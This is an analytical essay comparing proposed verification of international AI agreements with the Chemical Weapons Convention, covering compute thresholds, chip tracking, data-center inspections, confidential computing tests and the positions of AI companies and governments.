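Companies and governments would be unlikely to accept a limit on AI capabilities unless they could check that their rivals obeyed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require laboratories in several countries to verify that the others "have actually stopped." *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests the OPCW as a template. The reporting and inspection rules for chemicals translate fairly well to data centers and chips, but badly to the AI models that companies train on them.

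### Counterparts to the chemical rules

| Chemical system | Possible AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules of chemicals | Lists of dangerous capabilities | A laboratory can identify a listed chemical, but testers can miss a capability |
| Tonnage thresholds | Amount of computing used in training | Better methods get more out of the same computing |
| Declarations of plants and output | Declarations of data centers and training runs | Checking a declaration may require access to the whole product |
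| Routine inspections | Visits to data centers and tests of models | A visitor learns little by looking at the machines |
| Managed access | Secure computers that test a model and release only the result | The technology is unfinished |
| Limits on trade with non-members | Limits on sales of chips and cloud services | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |

A treaty could grade capabilities as the schedules grade chemicals. Helping a novice make a biological weapon might go in the top group, and finding software flaws might go in a lower one because defenders also need to do it. It would be difficult to decide whether a model belongs on the list. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that earlier treaties relied on physical measurements. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutron emissions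 to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No instrument can measure a model's capabilities this way, so testers have to give it tasks, and a model that fails might have succeeded if they had asked differently.

Computing is much easier to measure, so most proposals use it as a substitute, counting it in operations, or single calculations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that would ban training above a fixed amount. The ceilings ranged from 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10^27. Training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The lowest ceiling would have banned models that companies were already selling, while the highest would have allowed training runs 100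 times as large.

The CWC's trade rules may be the easiest part of the treaty to copy, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, but a developer in one of those countries could still rent chips over the internet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is the only one of the eight proposals that would restrict this. It also has the lowest ceiling on training.

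### A training run above the threshold

Suppose a treaty requires companies to declare any training run above 10^26 operations before starting it. A company plans to train a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. That comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the company must declare the run.

Daley describes how such a rule might work between the United States and China. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and data center operators to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run by both governments would compare those records with an inventory of chips and ask for managed access if they did not match.

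*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an AI company would have to disclose. The company would declare the chips it owned and what it did with them, including the model's weights, the training data and code, intermediate results and records of how heavily the chips had been used. By contrast, a chemical company that makes unlisted chemicals doesn't even have to name them. Under the paper's proposal, AI companies would submit their data through systems designed to keep it secret, so that nobody at the inspectorate could simply read it.

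The inspectors would then have four things to establish.

Inspectors would first check that the company had trained the model it declared. The company would save copies of the model during training. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on a secure computer, and see whether they got the same result. Repeating 1 percent of the training run would take 500 chips 90 days.

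Next, they would test the finished model for a prohibited capability, or check whether the company had run the safety tests the treaty required.

They would also need to know whether the data center had done anything else. Suppose its power meters show that the chips worked at full capacity for 90 days, but the declared training accounts for only two thirds of that work. The unexplained third is about 5 × 10^25 operations, and two such periods would be enough for a secret run above the threshold. Chemical inspectors audit a plant's raw materials in much the same way.

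Finally, the inspectors would have to be confident that the company had no other large data center, which they could not establish by inspecting the declared one.

### Weights, training methods and customer data

A model's weights are the most valuable thing an AI company would put at risk, because a competitor who copied them would have the finished model without paying to train it. A drug company's most valuable bacterial strain is similar in this way.

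Training methods are easier to give away by accident. A rival could learn from the code and data how to build a similar model, and even power readings might reveal something about the training process. Daley warns that as AI gets better at analyzing such records, inspectors will catch more violations but also learn more that they don't need to know.

Inspections could expose customer data if a company also ran its products on the chips being inspected. To check a company's claim that, for example, a third of its data center was answering customers' questions, inspectors might need a sample of the questions and answers. Those could include medical details or another company's secrets, and the customers would not have agreed to an inspection.

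AI has one advantage over chemistry here, because inspectors could test a model without holding a copy. A chip feature called Confidential Computing is meant to make this possible. The company and the inspectors each supply encrypted data that only a program approved by both can use. The chip runs the program and releases a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail." The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could probably break existing versions, and a foreign intelligence agency would have a strong reason to try.

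The two sides would also disagree about who could see the test questions. A company would want to read them first to check that they would not reveal its secrets, but it could then prepare its model to pass them. OPCW inspectors face a similar problem when host officials copy their notebooks. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private and limiting how much information the answers can carry, which seems a reasonable compromise if the secure computer works.

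### Methods that work now and methods still in research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data center visits as possible today, though they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a proposal for the most demanding kind of audit, which would include short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips. The researchers who proposed this audit said it was not yet feasible.

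*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers methods that export officials could introduce with existing technology. One is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known location. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A more intrusive method is to audit how much computing cloud providers rent to each customer.

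| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centers | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centers | Usable now, unreliable for smaller sites |
| Timing checks on chips | Whether an exported chip is where the buyer says | Possible with existing technology |
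| Audits of cloud providers | Who rented how much computing | Possible with existing technology |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the company trained the model it declared | Research |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | What the chips were doing | Research |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips were doing | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure enough |

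The methods that work now are mainly useful for finding and counting chips. Most methods for determining what the chips are doing are still being researched. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expected that companies and governments could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

Some of that work has since appeared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a group of chips, even if the two sides do not trust the same processor. These records would provide raw evidence of what a declared data center had done, but the method does not address undeclared ones.

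Satellites can find many data centers if they are large enough. Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum detectable size at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use. One image classifier they cite detected every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A group of 100 chips fits in a shipping container and looks from outside like ordinary air-conditioned equipment.

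Sales records help, but they leave a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect further work to account for most of the rest but still leave about a million untraced. That would be enough for 20 data centers like the one in the example, although a data center of that size would be difficult to hide.

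### Thresholds that age and models that spread

A tonne of thiodiglycol makes about as much mustard agent today as it did in 1997. Computing thresholds become outdated much faster than chemical ones, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the number of operations needed halves every year. After three years, 6,250 of the same chips could do what once took 50,000. The training run would then fall below the reporting threshold, and the data center would be small enough to miss in satellite images.

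Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but then they would have to monitor more companies and search for smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centers would be the first part of the system to fail. Tracking new chips would hold up better, since under a treaty each one could be followed from the factory.

Another option is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a restriction, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. A few people can do this research with far less equipment than it takes to train a leading model, so these rules would probably be harder to enforce and would intrude more on ordinary work.

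Baker and colleagues accept that no threshold can permanently stop a capability from spreading. They think verification should cover the most advanced models, so that governments understand new dangers and prepare defenses before smaller developers catch up. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, likewise argues that an agreement should give safety research more time and need not be permanent. This aim is sensible but more modest than that of the CWC, which bans chemical weapons permanently.

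The OPCW could watch a government destroy a ton of mustard agent and know that the ton was gone, but if a company deleted a prohibited AI model, inspectors could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Chip controls would still limit how many people could use a stolen model at once, because running a model, like training one, takes computing power. They would help much less if the model could do serious damage while running on a few machines.

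### The case for an OPCW-style body

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new international organization modeled on the OPCW, especially in how it would involve industry. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and Uppsala University published it. It draws on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In two-country treaties, the countries nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with many members used an international organization's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times as often as two-country treaties did.

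Their organization would work in three layers. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, plus any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would visit others if the data looked odd or a government asked. A challenge inspection would start automatically if the network detected unusual computing activity.

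No government has ever been willing to request a challenge inspection from the OPCW. The automatic trigger is meant to solve this problem, and it could help because nobody would have to make an accusation. But much of the data would come from the suspected country, which could falsify its electricity records or argue for a trigger so insensitive that it never went off. Inspectors would also still need that country's government to let them in.

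Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise three objections to their own comparison. One is that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This overstates the contrast, because the CWC also covers chemicals with ordinary uses, such as ink solvents. Their underlying point is still right, since an inspector can test a plant for sarin but has to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

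The second is pay. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The organization would struggle to hire people who understood the models, and might soon lose those it did hire to the companies they had inspected. The third is speed. The OPCW's procedures have changed little since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision.

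One proposal is to rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use visits as a backup. This would require fewer expert inspectors, but it depends on the technology that is least ready.

Wasil is more worried about what happens after inspectors find a violation. The OPCW could suspend Syria's privileges, but Russia protected Syria from stronger action in the UN Security Council. An international AI organization would have the same weakness if the violator were the United States, China, or one of their allies. Better inspections could at least give other governments evidence to act on.

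Such a body has attracted some political interest. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the United States did not join them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures.

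### Rules that companies would accept

The heads of three leading AI companies already say they want some oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) compared their proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block the release of a model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government. By September, the three companies were reportedly planning their own standards authority (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

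Anthropic has also let outside evaluators into the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would provide for such evaluators, require audits, and limit how fast AI could improve itself, but he rejected a pause in development.

凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, includes criticism from Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Hill replied that those examiners can order a bank to stop doing something, while the evaluators could only investigate and report. She said that if a company also chose its evaluators and could ignore them, they would look much like an internal compliance department.

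According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed rules would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. This would be a real improvement, and companies would lose little by accepting it unless they had planned to choose a lenient evaluator.

Other protections could win companies' support without weakening the check much. Tests that release only a pass or a fail would protect the weights. Uniform rules would stop a careless competitor from gaining an advantage. Chip makers might even make money from inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could relax some export bans if they could verify how foreign buyers used the chips. Chemical companies likewise hoped the CWC would loosen export controls.

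Some limits on inspectors would be safe only if other parts of the system worked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the drug industry's opposition to the BWC protocol and suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. These checks would reveal almost nothing about the company's model, but they would be almost no use for judging compliance until the remote monitoring worked.

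How the treaty counted computing could matter just as much. Companies might prefer to count each training run separately. The company in the example could then train for 45 days, stop, and begin a "new" run from the model it already had. Each half would use about 8 × 10^25 operations, so the company would not have to declare either one. Counting all the computing that went into a model would close this gap but would require more record-keeping.

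The most damaging concession would probably be to limit inspectors to the chips that a company had declared for training. Companies would have a legitimate reason to ask for this, since their other chips would be handling customers' data. But a secret training run would use those other chips. American officials left a similar gap when they drew the boundaries of chemical plants narrowly.

Governments may do more than companies to create such gaps, as they did with chemical weapons. The notes to the draft superintelligence treaty acknowledge that some countries might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities. If that kept inspectors out, a company with a defense contract could carry out a prohibited training run there for its government.
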